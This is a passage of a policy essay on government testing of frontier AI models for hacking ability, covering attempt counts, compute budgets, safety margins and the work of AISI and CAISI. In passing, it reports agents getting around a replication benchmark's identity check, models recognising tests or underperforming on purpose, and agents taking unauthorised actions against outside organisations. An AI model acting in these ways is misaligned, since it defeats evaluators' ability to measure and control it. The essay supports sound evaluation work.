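Relative assessments are the cheapest, and they can usually clear a model that is well behind the frontier. They are poor at clearing a new frontier model, because one ability can improve sharply while general scores stay on trend. Bottleneck assessments depend on experts identifying the right bottleneck, and an agent may find a way around it, as Palisade Research's agents avoided RepliBench's identity check. A government therefore also needs simulations for the most capable models.

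The testers should also split the scenario into component tasks. The AI Security Institute does this for autonomy, with separate tests of precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research. Before each component test, the testers should complete the earlier steps themselves. Otherwise too few attempts reach the late steps to measure performance on them, as happened with the last step in Palisade's test of Claude Opus 4.

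### Progress while the score is zero

Testers should report partial credit beside full success. These invented results are for two successive models on a six-step version of the hospital attack:

| Measure | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attack completed | 0 of 100 attempts | 0 of 100 attempts |
| Steps completed before failing, on average | 0.6 of 6 | 1.5 of 6 |
| Attack completed when testers have done the first half | 0 of 100 attempts | 22 of 100 attempts |
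| Whole attack completed against weak defences | 1 of 100 attempts | 35 of 100 attempts |

The first row shows no change between the models, while the other three show that the newer one is much closer to succeeding. The third row also shows an existing danger, since a skilled criminal could do the first half and leave the rest to the agent. But partial credit can't replace the first row, because a model that always fails at the same point will never complete an attack.

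The last two rows are easier versions of the test, which are most useful when every model scores zero on the real one. Testers can complete part of the task themselves, as in the hinted scaling laws, or weaken the defences one at a time. Hints have so far forecast scores only on academic tests, so a government should treat a forecast for hacking as a rough guide. A failure on the easier version is more informative, because a model that can't finish even after testers have done five of the six steps is probably further from the full ability than a zero on the real test could show.

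### Enough attempts

When a model fails every attempt, the number of attempts sets a limit on how reassuring that is. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate still consistent with n failures, at 95 percent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate | Chance that someone with 100 tries succeeds at least once, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
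| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

If testers fail a hundred times out of a hundred, the true success rate could still be high enough to give an attacker with a hundred tries about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same holds for any number of attempts, so a test gives almost no assurance against an attacker who can try as many times as the testers did. To push the attacker's chance of succeeding at all below 5 percent, the testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures.

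Running thousands of attempts is rarely affordable for long tasks. If each attempt uses 50 million tokens at an assumed price of $1 per million, a hundred attempts at a single task cost $5,000 and 5,840 cost $292,000. Testing each step separately is cheaper. If an attack has five steps and the model completes each one 30 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.24 percent of the time, or about once in 400 attempts. A hundred short attempts at each step would be enough to estimate that rate to within a factor of about two. The estimate is probably too high, because an agent is likely to do worse when it continues from its own half-finished work than from the tidy starting point testers provide.

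Testers can also concentrate their attempts on tests whose results are still uncertain. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Testers should spread their attempts across many different test networks, because a hundred failures on one network may reflect a single obstacle that other networks don't have.

### A stated effort

Testers should report how much effort went into each result, including the prompts, tools, fine-tuning, staff time and computing power they used. No tester can find the upper limit of what a model can do, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. This ties elicitation to the threat model. For the hospital attack, testers would ask what the criminals could get the model to do with $20,000 and a month.

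Computing power alone can greatly change a model's test results. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% time horizon for hacking was about 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when it could use 50 million. If horizons double every four months, that sevenfold gap amounts to 11 months of progress. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a test with a fixed token limit underestimates each new generation by more.

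The cost of testing will grow too. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly with the time a person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and a test at the edge of what models can do would need four to eight times as many tokens. Falling prices and more efficient models may offset some of the increase in cost.

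More computing power doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. METR (2026) concludes that a plain score is adequate when extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. For hacking agents, a government should therefore publish scores at several budgets. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks.

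Testers also need versions of the model with the safeguards turned down, or they will mistake refusals for inability. In earlier joint exercises between governments, cited by AISI, minor changes in method had a large effect on the results. Testers need one fixed set-up for comparing models and the strongest available one for safety decisions, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Models can also recognise a test or perform below their ability on it, so testers should investigate any score that is lower than a model's other results suggest.

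### Hidden questions and replacements

A government should keep its test questions secret so that they don't end up in training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 that grades models on data it does not share, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). A government has an advantage here over academic researchers, who usually publish their tests.

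Keeping test questions secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. A secret test with as many errors as the first version of FrontierMath could mislead officials for years. Outside experts with security clearance should check the questions before use. Once it retires the questions, the government can publish any that aren't dangerous in themselves.

The testers should write harder tasks before the current ones become too easy, as the longest tasks in AISI's hacking set did for Claude Mythos Preview. When they add new tasks, they should run a few older models on both the old and new sets. Otherwise, when the questions change, as METR's did in January, the difference in scores looks like a change in the models.

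### The safety margin and the timetable

Even a perfect test is out of date by the time of the next one. The alarm therefore has to go off below the dangerous level, with enough room for the progress that models will make in between. If ability doubles every d months, then in t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Suppose the hospital attack becomes feasible for a model with a 16-hour time horizon, and the government tests every six months. If horizons double every four months, they will grow about 2.8 times between tests. If they double every 89 days, the figure METR found for the period since 2024, they will grow about four times. The government also needs time to act on a result, which might take another three months:

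| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Alarm level | Growth in 9 months | Alarm level with time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours | 4.8 times | 3.4 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 3.9 hours | 8.4 times | 1.9 hours |

The right doubling time depends on how testers elicit a model's capabilities. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. If the measured capability doubles every four months at the lower budget, it doubles every two and a half months at the higher one, and grows 5.3-fold in six months instead of 2.8-fold.

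Measurement uncertainty calls for a further margin. When an estimate is as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, a cautious regulator would compare the top of the interval with the danger level. METR (2025) describes a safety framework in which the size of the margin depends on how uncertain the developer is.

With all these margins applied, nearly every frontier model will trigger a warning. That is tolerable if a warning leads to closer testing and preparation of safeguards, but it would be hard to defend if it led straight to a ban. A margin set as a multiple of an earlier score also works only for abilities that improve fairly steadily. When success rates jump between two releases, as in Palisade's tests, evaluators have to rely on the component tasks for warning.

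Testers should rerun the tests on a regular schedule, and also whenever a developer finishes a new model, changes a model's post-training or adds much better tools, or a drop in prices lets attackers afford far more attempts. They should also plan for hacking ability to spread from closed models to open ones. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the hospital attack becomes possible with a closed model, the model's developer can restrict access, but the hospital may have less than half a year before criminals can download a model that is just as good.

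### What government institutes do now

Britain's AISI, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, comes closest to this design. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and priority access to computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release and advises developers on safety.

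AISI has no power to approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye notes, and its access depends on voluntary agreements. Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how fragile that access is. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and he acknowledged that a country that relies on other people's technology can't assume such access is permanent.

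The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those CAISI already had with other developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

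CAISI's own position is less secure than its access to models, and tests that have to stay comparable for years need a more stable institution to run them. In May, CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and one director had lasted only four days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has advanced a bill to write the centre into law.

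The most important US decisions about testing models for hacking have moved elsewhere. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order rules out compulsory licences. A month is enough for most automated tests, but not for many experiments with human participants, such as large studies of persuasion.

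The administration finished the details of this voluntary scheme in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This is a good way to deal with hidden errors, because people who didn't write the questions could check them while keeping them secret.

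The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the risk is serious enough, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, can advise it on the science but has no authority over developers. These powers apply to models that companies offer in the EU, so they give the AI Office no routine right to test a model before release.

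A government that wanted early warning would need technical staff like AISI's and a power like the EU's to insist on access, extended to models before release. It could start from AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, which includes the design of AISI's testing platform and much of the code for other organisations to copy. An international network with ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on good practice in July, according to AISI (2026). Smaller countries could share hidden tests through such a network, though each country that holds the questions adds to the risk of a leak.

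### Abilities nobody thought to test

The strongest objection to this design is that a test finds only what its designers thought to look for. The threat model for the hospital attack came from people imagining what criminals might do. If a future model can do harm in a way nobody has imagined, every component test, hint and safety margin will have been designed for other dangers. More questions of the same kind can't fix this, so a government needs methods that don't start from a list of dangers.

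Open-ended exploration is the most direct method. Testers give experts time with a model and no fixed task, or read records of what agents did during other tests. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 such records, many of them dozens of pages long. It found refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model look weaker than it is. It also found characteristic ways in which models fail. Reading the records can also reveal behaviour that nobody set out to measure. In 2026 AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations.

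Exploration doesn't produce a success rate, and what it finds depends on who does it. A group of programmers may never discover that a model is good at designing chemical processes. Some abilities appear only when the model is combined with classified data or special equipment that the testers don't have.

Developers can also look for unexpected abilities during training. They can run hundreds of short tests on each saved checkpoint, covering as many subjects as possible, and have people investigate any score that rises much faster than the rest. This could catch an ability months before release, leaving time to prepare. The method works badly for agents, which often need later training before they can use tools, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning. An ability can also appear between two checkpoints or come from software built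 after training. A government sees these results only if the developer shares them.

After release, millions of users try things that no tester would have thought of. Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever they learn something important about a model's abilities. Companies can watch for unusual patterns in how customers use their models, as far as privacy allows. Governments can study public evidence, as AISI did when it analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what people use agents for. But nobody can monitor an open model that runs on a private computer, and careful criminals will spread their requests across many accounts. Monitoring also misses models that a company uses only internally.

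Incident reports cover some of those cases, because the victim of an attack may notice it even if the developer doesn't. The EU and the American states already require developers to report serious incidents. Britain is considering how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services, not AI companies. That would leave out most near misses during development, which give the earliest warning.

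ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a US House bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those that involve AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings, which may encourage companies to be open with it. But as with all incident reporting, the harm would usually have happened before the board had anything to investigate. Investigators may also never learn that an AI system was involved, and harm that builds up slowly, such as mass persuasion, may produce no incident to report.

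All four methods could still miss an ability if nobody prompts for it, no cheap test involves it and no user has discovered it. An undiscovered ability does little damage unless the model starts to use it unprompted. The danger comes when one person finds it and tells others, because a technique can spread in days and a new test takes weeks or months to build. A government can shorten that delay by keeping staff, computing power and model access in reserve for unplanned tests. Testers should also run the new test on older models, since a model already in public use may have had the ability all along.
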